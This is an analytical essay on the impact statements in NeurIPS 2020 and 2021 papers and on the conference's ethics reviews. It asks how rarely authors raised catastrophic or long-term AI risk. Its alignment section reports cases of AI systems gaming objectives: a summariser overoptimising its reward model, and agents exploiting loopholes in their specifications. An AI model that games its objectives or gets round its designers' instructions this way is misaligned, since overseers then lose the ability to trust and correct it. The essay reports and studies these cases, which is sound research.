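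"Malicious" is a better clue to misuse. It occurred 113 times, so at most 6% of statements contained it, but the share about misuse could be higher because some may have used other words, such as "adversaries", "abuse" or "bad actors". Privacy gives some idea of how many statements a single-word count misses. If the 19.3% that Nanayakkara and colleagues found in their sample held for all the papers, about 366 statements dealt with privacy. The word occurred only 403 times, though authors who discuss a subject often repeat its name. Many statements therefore probably discussed privacy without using the word, or the sample had a somewhat higher share of statements about privacy than the full set.

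Birhane and colleagues tested automatic methods, including keyword searches, on their own collection and found that they favoured values that are easy to identify and missed or misidentified those that authors expressed more subtly. So a harm that authors describe in many different ways will look rarer in a word count than a harm with a fixed name. Bias and privacy have fixed names, but in 2020 NeurIPS authors in general had no fixed name for the possibility that people might lose control of advanced machines.

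Ashurst and colleagues list the most common words for areas of application, ending with "industry", which occurred 73 times. Neither "military" nor "weapons" is on the list. Since they included "malicious", they would presumably have included either word if it had been more frequent than "industry". If so, fewer than 4% of statements contained the word "military", and fewer than 4% contained "weapons". This inference depends on how they sorted the words, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

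They also compared favourable and unfavourable language using WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. On average, synonyms of "positive" occurred 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. At least one synonym of "positive" appeared in 90% of statements, and at least one of "negative" in 80%. Authors mentioned strengths about twice as often as limitations.

Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude proxy, and the word counts support them. An average of 3.6 uses per statement means about 6,800 in the whole dataset, more than twice as many as for "learning", the most common word. The list of synonyms must have been long or have included some very general words, so 80% is probably too high an estimate of how many authors described a harm. Even half that figure would be far above the 2% in the influential papers from before the rule. The requirement did get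 authors to write about negative effects, so a general refusal to discuss harm does not explain why they almost never mentioned the largest dangers.

About 380 statements contained no word from the negative list. At most 185 of these were opt-outs, so at least a tenth of the authors who did write a statement used no such word. Nanayakkara and colleagues found the same tendency by reading statements. Some authors left out negative consequences, others said there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly.

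### Authors who thought only of disasters

In the earliest and smallest of these studies, Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 accepted NeurIPS papers that their authors had posted online before the December workshop's deadline. They listed themes with quotations but no counts, so the study is evidence that certain habits existed, but not of how common they were. Some authors may also have rewritten their statements before the final version.

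Some authors took "harm" to mean only harm connected with war, government or "mass disaster". Boyarskaya and colleagues quote a statement that the work "does not pose foreseeable risks regarding defense, security, and other sensitive fields", which they attribute to three preprints. One of these, by Aksan and colleagues, is about representing drawn strokes, which surely did not threaten national security.

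These authors had danger on the largest scale in mind, if only as a category that their own paper clearly did not belong to. A search of the statements for "war", "security" or "disaster" would count sentences like this one as mentions of catastrophic risk, although the authors were denying that any such risk existed. An accurate count would require reading the statements to separate warnings from denials.

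Boyarskaya and colleagues criticised authors who considered only disasters for overlooking harms to individuals, particularly people from disadvantaged groups. Someone worried about extinction might instead complain that these authors dismissed catastrophic risk in half a sentence. Both complaints can be true of the same statement, and neither implies that authors had thought too much about catastrophes.

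Other habits in the 35 preprints affect how to interpret the absence of any discussion of future systems. Some authors treated technical progress as a benefit in itself. One group suggested that their method could be used in robotics and wrote that machine learning for robotics "has potential of revolutionizing technology". Boyarskaya and colleagues classify this as confusing a technical advance with a positive impact. It also supports the 2018 proposal's point that researchers readily predict the good their work will do, in this case on a very large scale.

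Some authors also put the responsibility on other people. In one preprint, the authors warned that "some engineers" might deliberately use the algorithm to harm a system's performance, and traced the risk to the users' motives. Authors who reason this way do write about misuse, but usually by a single careless or hostile customer rather than a state or a terrorist group.

Other statements were better. Pleiss and colleagues warned that a badly calibrated model, one whose stated confidence does not match how often it is right, could lead to poor risk management in high-risk applications. They also warned against relying too much on fully automated methods. Of the published quotations, this warning comes closest to describing a loss of control over a machine, though in context it seems to be about engineers letting software choose their settings. Sharma and Kaul pointed out that their work could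 take jobs from people who label data on crowdsourcing sites, a concrete harm to an identifiable group.

### How rare mentions of catastrophic risk were

Neither of the two main studies reports a category for catastrophic risk, existential risk or dangers from more capable future systems. It is tempting to conclude that nobody wrote about them, and to support the conclusion with statistics. Suppose that a share *p* of all the statements mentioned catastrophic risk. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains no such mention is

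(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If Nanayakkara and colleagues had looked for catastrophic risk in their sample and found no case, we could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 1%, or about 19 of the 1,898 papers. The limit falls to 17 papers if we account for the sample covering nearly a sixth of the total.

The study gives no count of statements about catastrophic or long-term risk, so it does not establish that there were none. Researchers who group sentences into themes do not normally publish a theme for every point that only one or two authors raised. The rarest theme in the table above, media and misinformation, covered 18 statements. Nothing in the study shows that 18 was a cut-off, but a subject that came up five times in 300 statements could easily have gone without a label or been included in a broader theme.

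The upper limit rises quickly if the sample contained a few mentions. One would suggest about six papers in total, with a limit of about 30. Five would suggest about 32 papers, with a limit of about 66, or 3.5%. In the extreme case of 17 mentions, one fewer than for misinformation, the estimate would be about 108 papers and the limit about 160. Seventeen seems very unlikely, because researchers who had read that many warnings of catastrophe would surely have remarked on them. Five is harder to rule out, especially if the warnings were short and vague.

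There appears to be no published count of how often the statements use the words "existential", "extinction" and "catastrophic". Ashurst and colleagues put the text of every statement online with their code, so a search for these words would take minutes. Until someone counts them, the claim that authors rarely mentioned catastrophic risk remains an inference from which themes and words were common.

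A search would also need care, because all three words have other uses in NeurIPS papers. "Catastrophic forgetting" is the standard name for a neural network's loss of an old skill while learning a new one. In psychology and neuroscience, the main subject area of 69 papers, "extinction" means the fading of a learned response. "Existential" has a technical sense in logic. Missed statements would be at least as common as false matches, since an author might write about "humanity losing control" or "irreversible harm to civilisation" without using any of the three words. Someone would have to draw up a longer list of words, read every sentence that matched, and then read a random sample of the other statements to estimate what the list had missed.

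Explicit warnings of human extinction probably appeared in fewer than 1% of the 2020 statements. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. It assumes that such a warning would stand out among remarks about efficiency and bias, so a researcher studying the consequences described in the statements would probably have reported it even if it occurred only once or twice.

It is much harder to estimate how many statements mentioned long-term risks short of extinction. Remarks on the dangers of increasingly capable systems could be vague enough to pass as comments on reliability or on the future of the field. The statements rarely discussed timing, which suggests that such remarks were unusual. An upper limit of a few per cent seems reasonable, but no study has established a firm one.

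Misuse at scale was certainly more common. About 6% of the sample touched on media and misinformation, which would be roughly 114 papers in the whole set, though sampling error could put the true share anywhere from 4% to 9%. Some of those papers may have described ways to detect false news, and others may have been concerned with a few fake images rather than a campaign aimed at millions of voters. But misuse for surveillance or cyberattacks would have fallen under different themes. The number of papers warning of deliberate harm to very many people could be a few dozen or well over a hundred, depending mostly on how large a harm must be to count.

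These estimates apply only to accepted papers. NeurIPS rejected most of its 2020 submissions and did not publish their statements, so nobody outside the review process can check whether those statements differed. Authors could also revise the statements in accepted papers after the decision, and NeurIPS required a few to do so. The published text might therefore be somewhat more careful about harm than what reviewers saw.

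## The 2020 statements that did raise large-scale or long-term danger

Some authors wrote about large-scale harm, or about systems more capable than their own. Five examples show how they described the danger and connected it to their paper. One comes from the GPT-3 paper, three from papers on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and one from an ordinary paper on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial, error and reward. These examples stand out for their subject or wording, so they don't show how common such remarks were.

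### GPT-3 and deliberate misuse

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) has the longest of the year's impact statements. The paper introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, ten times as many as earlier models of the same type. Staffing helps explain the statement's length. According to the paper's list of contributions, one person did the threat analysis, another did the analysis of bias, and a third led the work on ethical impacts. Most teams at NeurIPS probably had nobody to spare for this.

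Brown and colleagues approached misuse as a computer security team would, identifying threats and then judging how likely and how damaging each could be. The possible misuses they list include misinformation, spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), abuse of legal and governmental processes, and fraudulent student essays. All of these activities are limited by the need for people who can write convincingly, and a model that writes well removes that limit. GPT-3 could produce several paragraphs that readers found hard to distinguish from human writing, which Brown and colleagues called "a concerning milestone".

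Brown and colleagues then considered who might misuse the model, starting with people of low or moderate skill and resources. They monitored forums and chat groups where such people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. They had found a good deal of talk about misuse after OpenAI released GPT-2, the previous model, in 2019, but fewer experiments since then and no successful deployments. The talk also tended to follow media coverage. They concluded that this group was not an immediate threat, although much more reliable models could change that.

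The second group consists of skilled and well-funded organisations with long-term plans, some of them working for states. Security specialists call them advanced persistent threats. They rarely discuss their operations in public, so Brown and colleagues consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in these groups' operations since GPT-2. The analysts thought the models might not yet justify a large investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that they were better than existing ways of producing text. The lack of change is weak reassurance, since a state agency that was only experimenting with the models would leave no trace in its operations. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), mentions that several governments had experimented with that model, but Brown and colleagues did not repeat this.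 *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a discussion about GPT-3 and similar models, reports that participants were still asking whether to worry more about profit-seekers producing low-grade spam or about states running disinformation campaigns.

Brown and colleagues thought that incentives for misuse depended mainly on cost and reliability. If a disinformation bot produced gibberish even 1% of the time, someone would still have to check its output, which would limit the size of the operation. They suspected that researchers would "eventually" develop models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more, but they gave no date. They hoped to reduce the harm through research, prototypes and coordination with other developers. They wrote nothing more about more capable successors, and the only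 danger they described in these remarks came from the people using the models.

The statement doesn't mention loss of control. In the paper's section on GPT-3's limitations, Brown and colleagues suggested that useful language systems "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions. People who worry about loss of control worry about goal-directed systems, but the paper presents the idea as a way to build better products. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 research, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper about accidents that can follow from badly specified objectives, so lack of familiarity can't explain the omission. The team may have judged that a text predictor was too far from a goal-directed system to bring up the risk.

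The section on bias has much firmer evidence, because Brown and colleagues could test the model they had. For 83% of the 388 occupations they tested, GPT-3 was more likely to continue a sentence with a word for a man than with one for a woman. For most occupations, this bias grew when they put "competent" before the job title. In five of the seven model sizes, text about Black people had a lower sentiment score than text about any other racial group. GPT-3 also associated words such as "terrorism" more with Islam than with other religions.

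The GPT-3 statement covers energy briefly. Training the model took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), compared with tens for GPT-2, but generating 100 pages of text could use as little as 0.4 kilowatt-hours, worth a few cents. The pages on bias are the best part of the statement by the standard of rigour that Hecht recommended to reviewers. The pages on misuse rely on forum monitoring and expert opinion, which may have been the best evidence anyone could gather about a danger that had not yet appeared.

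### Three papers on alignment

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The usual difficulty is that the objective designers give a system leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which also appeared at NeurIPS 2020, modelled this mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, but the machine's objective covers only some of these features.

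Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value *U* is the sum of the four. Users' attention is finite, which the model represents as a limit on the sum of squares:

*U* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, where *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*² ≤ 100

The best possible total is 20, with each feature at 5. Suppose the designers reward only the first two, and that no feature can fall below zero. The system will then push *a* and *b* up to about 7.1 each and let the others fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. A site that started near the balanced arrangement would end up worse off even though its objective had steadily improved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps optimising any fixed incomplete objective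 will eventually leave the person arbitrarily worse off, provided the neglected features can fall far enough. They also showed that people can gain if they can revise the objective along the way. The examples in their introduction range from King Midas, who starved because everything he touched turned to gold, to clickbait and online polarisation, and do not go as far as human extinction.

The first of the three alignment statements accompanies an experiment that showed the same effect on a small scale. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a "reward model" to predict which one they would prefer, and then trained a language model to score well with it. Light training improved the summaries, but as the training got heavier, people liked them less and less, until the reward model's scores were negatively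 correlated with human preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote in their discussion of broader impacts that they did the research mainly for the benefits of aligning algorithms with their designers' preferences. In the short term, they thought better training might reduce problems such as video recommendations that promote clickbait. In the long term, they expected more capable systems to be harder to keep safe, because their mistakes "might be more difficult to spot, and the consequences will be more severe". They contrasted a bad news summary, which does little harm and which anyone can check against the article, with software that drives a car by imitating people. The passage is clearly about long-term risk, but its only example of severe consequences is a car, so it is unclear whether it is also about catastrophe.

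Stiennon and colleagues also warned that the same techniques would let malicious people train models to manipulate beliefs, make users dependent on the technology, or produce abuse aimed at particular individuals. They admitted that there were "few obvious solutions" to this. They added that automation might cause large-scale unemployment, and that models trained on posts from Reddit, the discussion site, could repeat the biases in those posts. They recommended studying the harms before giving users access, and hiring people from affected groups to help decide what counts as good behaviour.

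A group at DeepMind wrote the second alignment statement, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). If the shortest route to a goal passes through a vase, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal will break the vase. The group gave its agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, which a broken vase would prevent. But in a simulated restaurant, this reward led the agent to take sushi off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eaten sushi also rules out future tasks. The group solved this by comparing the results of the agent's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. The exact version of the method avoided both problems in every test where it could be run. An approximation that took less computation, which the group needed for the largest puzzle, caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with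 three for an ordinary agent.

In the impact statement, the group argued that listing forbidden actions by hand would probably not work for more advanced systems, because such lists are usually incomplete and more capable systems "will be better at finding and exploiting gaps and loopholes in the specification". Present systems already do this, so the risk is both current and future. The group proposed replacing the lists with a general principle in the spirit of "do no harm". The behaviour they described is close to loss of control, since a capable machine gets round its designers' instructions. But they never described the consequences for people, so a careful coder would count the statement as long-term risk and probably not as catastrophic risk.

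The third statement has the strongest language. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, worked on the same problem with a different method, which reduces the agent's reward whenever an action would change its prospects too much:

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, nothing)|

Here *R* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. *Q* estimates how well the agent could still pursue another, randomly generated goal afterwards, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent loses reward for an action that leaves it much better or worse able to pursue that goal than doing nothing would. Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a grid game with living patterns that an agent can easily destroy while doing its job. In the task where new cells appeared at random, their agent earned 111% as much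 reward as a standard agent and caused 39% as many side effects. The method did worse in some other tasks.

In a 90-word impact statement, Turner and colleagues wrote that their method could help people use reinforcement learning where mistakes are costly, such as in robotics. They told developers to consider carefully how such algorithms "might produce policies with catastrophic impact" and not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. (A policy is an agent's way of choosing actions.) They also warned that the penalty might reduce performance in some applications, which could tempt developers to "cut corners" on safety for competitive advantage. Their own results support this concern, because their agent earned less reward than the standard one in one of the four tasks.

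It is less clear how large a catastrophe they meant. The paper's review of earlier work uses "catastrophic mistakes" for what can go wrong while an agent is training, which could mean a broken robot. But the introduction mentions possible future AI systems "which negatively transform the world" and cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, two of the best-known books on losing control of AI. Turner also had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. Readers who knew those books probably understood the sentence as a warning about extreme risk, but others could easily have missed it. Turner later included the SafeLife experiments in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), whose title makes the larger concern explicit.

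### A caveat about military use

*Promoting Stochasticity for Expressive Policies via a Simple and Efficient Regularization Method* (Zhou, Kuang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to encourage learning agents to try more varied actions, and tested it on continuous control tasks such as moving the joints of a simulated robot. Nothing in the abstract concerns war. According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, the impact statement describes the work's benefits and then ends with the caveat that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". Zhou and colleagues added that theirs was no exception.

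The caveat's reasoning applied equally to all 183 papers that Ashurst and colleagues counted under reinforcement learning and planning. It does not identify a weapon, victim or date, and it proposes no safeguard. Military activities also include logistics and training, so Zhou and colleagues may not have had large-scale harm in mind. Still, they accepted some responsibility for the uses of a general method when the FAQ allowed researchers presenting such methods to write that the broader impact discussion did not apply.

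Biggs and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar fact. They had improved a method for estimating the shape of human bodies from images, and Nanayakkara and colleagues quote their argument that the paper "does not introduce a radical new capability" and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. Both groups had taken a small step in a large field, but only the other group accepted a share of the field's dangers. Both arguments are reasonable, and which one is right matters to anyone worried about the combined effect of thousands of small steps.

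NeurIPS (2020) published four reviews of the paper by Zhou and colleagues. Reviewers questioned the size of the improvement, the clarity of the writing and the choice of tests, but none mentioned military use. The published reviews have no heading for broader impact, so reviewers may have answered the form's question about it privately. The record shows only that the caveat did not prevent acceptance.

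Two other groups described a weakening of human control in engineering terms, but neither suggested that people might be unable to regain it. Meng Zhou and colleagues trained several agents to cooperate and suggested that swarms of drones might deliver packages. They warned that the agents' behaviour "may not be rational or interpretable from the human perspective", then turned to possible problems of fairness. In another of the statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, Kumar and colleagues wrote that practitioners can find it difficult to predict how an algorithm will behave once someone deploys it.

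### Danger as motive and danger as cost

An author can mention a danger either as the reason for the research, because the paper will help prevent it, or as a possible result, because the paper might make it worse. The table sorts the five main examples this way.

| Statement | Largest danger | Path to harm | When | Safeguard | Motive or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Misinformation, fraud and similar abuse | Models replace human writers | Greater "eventually" | Research on mitigation, coordination among developers | Cost |
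| Stiennon and colleagues | Severe mistakes by capable systems; manipulation of beliefs | Crude objectives; malicious people using the same techniques | Long term for mistakes, no date for manipulation | Learning from human preferences; little for manipulation | Motive for mistakes, cost for manipulation |
| *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* | Capable systems that exploit loopholes | Incomplete lists of forbidden actions | Now, and worse later | A general principle for objectives | Motive |
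| Turner and colleagues | "Catastrophic impact" | Too much trust in a penalty, or pressure to do without it | No date | Caution by developers | Mostly motive, partly cost |
| Zhou and colleagues | Military use | Any reinforcement learning method could serve | No date | None | Cost |

These statements mainly present the danger from more capable systems acting on their own as a reason for doing the research, and the danger from malicious people as a harm the research might cause. One reason is probably that people who worry about future systems often choose to work on alignment. Authors also have an incentive to write this way, because a danger that the paper helps to prevent makes the research look more important, whereas one that it increases gives a reviewer a reason to object. Hullman's argument that candour could only hurt an author applies to admitting possible harms, and hardly at all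 to describing motives.

NeurIPS had asked for the negative outcomes "of their work", which, read strictly, covers only harms caused by the work itself. The DeepMind group seems to have read it this way, since under negative impacts it listed the extra energy that its method needs and the possibility of unexpected problems from gaps in the theory. A researcher who collected only the harms that authors attributed to their own papers would record the energy use but miss the warning about machines that exploit loopholes. Someone classifying the statements might also count that warning as a benefit, because the paper offers a remedy. Counts of negative consequences could therefore miss some of the statements that took long-term risk most seriously.

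An alignment researcher could also argue that alignment research itself adds to long-term danger. If people can control a system better, they may use it sooner and in more dangerous settings, and the control may later prove inadequate. The DeepMind group described the first half of this argument as a benefit. It wrote that without a reliable way to avoid side effects, people could deploy AI only in narrow domains, and that a general method would let society apply capable systems to harder problems. Turner and colleagues came closer to the second half, that the control may prove inadequate, when they warned developers against trusting the penalty blindly.

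Alignment also helps whoever gives the instructions. OpenAI researchers wrote in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) that better alignment could make it easier for malicious people to train harmful models. They added that their new technique, which splits a difficult task into smaller ones, amplified both the benefits and the risks of the earlier work.

None of the five statements contains the word "existential" or "extinction", and only Turner and colleagues used "catastrophic". "Existential" does appear in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), a proposal for a 2021 contest set in the video game Minecraft. In the part on impact, the organisers wrote that, according to some arguments, powerful agents with badly specified objectives "could cause an existential catastrophe". They too cited Russell and Bostrom.

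Even there, the danger appears under the heading of value alignment as a reason for the competition, which might help to solve the problem. Under a separate heading on malicious use, the organisers said that they saw no "concrete, probable negative impacts" from promoting the research, although someone could train a language model to produce hate speech. One proposal does not show that authors had become more willing to use such words, and its organisers had more space than a typical NeurIPS author. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which uses the word in its title, deals with the same problem of badly specified objectives and includes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in its review of earlier research.

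## The 2021 change from a required statement to a checklist

NeurIPS required the separate impact section for only one year. In March 2021 the new programme chairs announced a checklist of questions about responsible research. One question concerned harm to society, and authors could decide where in the paper to discuss it. The conference also published guidelines with examples of harm and sent many more papers to ethics reviewers. Authors had more guidance than in 2020 but were less obliged to write about impact.

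### Why the chairs dropped the section

*Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) gives the chairs' reasons for the change. The chairs concluded that authors wanted "more guidance" on doing research responsibly and "more flexibility" in how they wrote about it. They based this on authors' written responses to a survey about the 2020 conference, the December workshop on broader impacts, similar efforts elsewhere, and conversations with researchers inside and outside the NeurIPS community. They gave no figures from the survey, so their post doesn't show how many authors disliked the old section, or why.

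The checklist extended a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS had introduced in 2019. Authors answered each question with yes, no or "n/a", and could add a short justification and a pointer to the relevant part of the paper. Most questions were about openness, such as whether authors had described the limitations of their work. Ashurst and colleagues quote the question on harm: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The chairs preferred a yes but did not treat a no as grounds for rejection, so authors could comply without having thought about harm.

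The new question no longer asked about positive effects. It also had no equivalent of the 2020 call's phrase "future societal consequences", although "potential" impacts could still include distant ones. The page limit probably mattered more. Impact sections had not counted toward it in 2020, but now any discussion in the main text did. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impacts, but authors could also fill it with another experiment, which reviewers were more likely to notice. Dangers that most readers have never considered take longer to explain, so the limit probably discouraged discussion of catastrophic risks more than discussion of bias or privacy.

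The chairs tried to change the incentives. The 2021 NeurIPS reviewer guidelines said that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for openness about limitations and negative impacts, a direct response to Hullman's worry that candour could only hurt. On the review form, the question about these subjects now came before the overall score instead of after it. But a single question covered both limitations and societal impact, so a reviewer could answer it by writing only about limitations.

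### The harms in the guidelines

*NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) explained that NeurIPS had never had public guidelines on which practices or outcomes mattered ethically. Prunkl and colleagues, Nanayakkara and colleagues and the Partnership on AI had all asked for more structure. The drafting committee, which included specialists in AI ethics, two legal scholars and several machine learning researchers, started from the instructions given to ethics reviewers in 2020. Two members already knew the 2020 statements well. Deborah Raji had helped to organise the December workshop, and Kate Crawford had co-written the study of 35 preprints.

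The first part of the guidelines covered effects on society, and the second covered research practice, such as consent for the use of personal data. TMLR, a machine learning journal, has adapted the guidelines for its own authors and credits the original drafters. Its version lists seven kinds of harm:

- injury to living beings, for example through weapons
- safety and security problems, such as serious accidents
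- violations of human rights, including discrimination
- damage to people's livelihoods
- harmful surveillance
- severe damage to the environment
- deception that causes harm, such as fraud or the impersonation of public figures

NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) have the same seven kinds in almost the same words, so the 2021 list was probably very similar. (They add an eighth, with biochemical weapons as the example.)

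An author could have discussed a catastrophe under several of these headings, since weapons and serious accidents can kill very many people and forged speeches by politicians can affect a whole country. But the list sorts harms by type, as Nanayakkara and colleagues had done with the 2020 statements, and not by the number of people harmed. It has no heading for systems more capable than the one in the paper, or for people losing control of a machine. TMLR describes the list as non-exhaustive, so authors were free to add such dangers. TMLR also asks authors to discuss consequences "while avoiding excessive speculation". That phrase is not in NeurIPS's 2023 text, so the journal may have added it.

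The organisers mentioned equally familiar subjects elsewhere. When the chairs announced the checklist, they gave disinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of training huge models, fairness, privacy and security as examples. In December the conference held a panel, *How Should a Machine Learning Researcher Think About AI Ethics*, whose abstract mentions "valid concerns about data privacy, algorithmic bias, automation risk, potential malicious uses, and more". Apart from automation, these were largely the subjects that authors had chosen for themselves in 2020, when they had much less guidance.

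### What authors wrote in 2021

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, is the main study of the 2021 papers and was presented at a conference in August 2022. Three of the eight researchers had also worked on the study of 300 statements from 2020. Because a discussion of impact could now be anywhere in a paper, they wrote a program that found the first use of any of five phrases, such as "societal impact" or "broader impact", and copied the text from there to the next section heading. They ran it on the accepted papers and their appendices.

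The program found statements in 768 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020, 90% of accepted papers contained more than an opt-out. The 2021 statements were also a little shorter, and the median main-text statement had 113 words. About 81% of the papers with a statement had one in the main text and 29% had one in the appendix, so roughly one in ten had both.

The true share in 2021 may have been higher. To test the program, Liu and colleagues read 12 of the 1,566 papers in which it had found nothing, and none discussed societal impact. The same calculation as for the 2020 sample gives an upper limit of about 22% on the share that discussed it without using any of the program's five phrases. The program could therefore have missed up to about 345 papers, which would bring the total to nearly half of all accepted papers, still a steep fall from 2020. The search is weakest for the alignment papers, which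 often present danger as the motive for the research. If a paper did so in its introduction and used none of the five phrases, its warning would not appear in the data.

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements, 30% of those they had found. The table gives their main counts, which overlap because one statement could have several of the features.

| Feature of the statement | Statements | Share of the 231 |
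|---|---|---|
| Discussed positive effects | 84 | 36% |
| Warned about use outside the intended setting | 41 | 18% |
| Named malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce the harm | 26 | 11% |
| Traced harm to biased data or a biased earlier model | 23 | 10% |
| Declared that theoretical work had no societal impact | 18 | 8% |
| Carried out a way to reduce the harm | 5 | 2% |
| Claimed that the benefits outweighed the harms | 2 | 1% |

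(For the 23 statements about biased data, Liu and colleagues print 14%, but 23 out of 231 is 10%.)

The count of papers mentioning malicious users is the best available figure for misuse in either year, because the study of the 2020 statements did not report one. If the sample was typical, about 110 of the 2021 papers mentioned malicious users, or just under 5% of all accepted papers. Most examples were deepfakes, fake news or surveillance that invades privacy. Some authors described their method as both useful and dangerous, because exposing flaws in a neural network helps engineers repair them and attackers exploit them.

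Liu and colleagues noticed that authors often named the same few harms, which "differ widely in severity". Their example of a severe harm comes from Klicpera and colleagues, who wrote in a paper on learning from the structure of molecules that the work could help develop biochemical weapons. This is a clear case of authors naming a possible catastrophe as a harm of their research, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many other statements mentioned such weapons. They thought that authors who named a danger like chemical weapons should also explain why the benefits outweighed it, or readers would reasonably doubt the value of the work. That is a fair demand, but it makes a severe danger harder to mention than a mild one, particularly within a page limit.

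The concern nearest to loss of control came from Strouse and colleagues, who had trained agents to cooperate with people. They suggested using data on human preferences to adjust and filter the agents before deployment, "encouraging better alignment with human values". Liu and colleagues cite this as a remedy for misalignment between people and AI, but do not report how serious a harm Strouse and colleagues expected. Russell warns about losing control of AI, but Liu and colleagues cite his paper with Laidlaw, on learning what people prefer, for the risk of misuse by bad actors who might manipulate people.

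Many authors attributed any harm to causes outside their own work, such as hostile users, bad data or careless deployment. Chen and colleagues wrote that their new way of representing video could serve "a variety of purposes beyond our control". Others left the problem to future research or to practitioners, usually with a vague request for caution. Liu and colleagues worried that writing such a statement might strengthen researchers' belief that the consequences were not their responsibility. They recommended that authors think more about harm from well-intentioned users. Loss of control is a harm of that kind, because it can happen without anyone intending harm, and authors who consider only malicious use would miss it.

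### The ethics reviews

NeurIPS enlarged its ethics review in 2021. The organisers' account, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), reports that they recruited 105 ethics reviewers, up from 22 the year before. Ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. This time the organisers assigned two ethics reviewers to every flagged paper, including papers unlikely to be accepted, because they wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive".

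The consequences for authors were milder than before. NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which eventually met the conditions. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time for the final version. It also rejected a paper, partly for ethical reasons, from a new datasets track, which had its own reviewing process. Liu and colleagues write that rejection on ethical grounds alone first became possible in 2021, but NeurIPS had rejected four papers that way in 2020.

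A reviewer who flagged a paper could choose which of seven areas of expertise its ethics reviewers should have. Bengio, Raji and the other organisers based these areas on the issues that were common in 2020 and those they expected to see. The table shows how many ethics reviewers had expertise in each area and how many papers ordinary reviewers flagged for it.

| Area on the review form | Ethics reviewers | Papers flagged |
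|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact (e.g. human rights) | 47 | 52 |
| Privacy and security (e.g. consent) | 34 | 51 |
| Research integrity (e.g. plagiarism) | 24 | 47 |
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 92 | 34 |
| Responsible research practice (e.g. ethics board approval) | 45 | 30 |
| Legal compliance (e.g. copyright) | 13 | 28 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 43 | 22 |

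A reviewer worried about a pathogen or an uncontrollable agent would most naturally have chosen the first area, which reviewers flagged for 52 papers, or 0.6% of submissions. Most of those flags were probably about more ordinary applications. The form also had an "I don't know" option, so a few papers that prompted such worries could be missing from the 52.

The number of plagiarism cases shows how differently people understood the word "ethics". The organisers considered plagiarism out of scope for the ethics review and admitted that they had put it on the form by mistake. Many computer scientists would have expected it there. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes a 2014 proposal for an ethics board in that field that would mainly have handled plagiarism and disputes over credit.

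Whether a paper reached the ethics reviewers depended heavily on who reviewed it. Only 8 of the 9,122 submissions had flags from more than one reviewer. In an experiment run by the conference, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about half a paper, so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but still rarely. They agreed much more on quality. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that a second committee would replace about half of the accepted papers. By the same measure, the second committee would have replaced 20 of the first committee's 23 flagged papers.

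The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Based on the organisers' percentages, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39% of papers with two ethics reviews, neither did in about 35%, and they split on the remaining 26%. The organisers concluded that reviewers needed better guidance on what counted as an issue.

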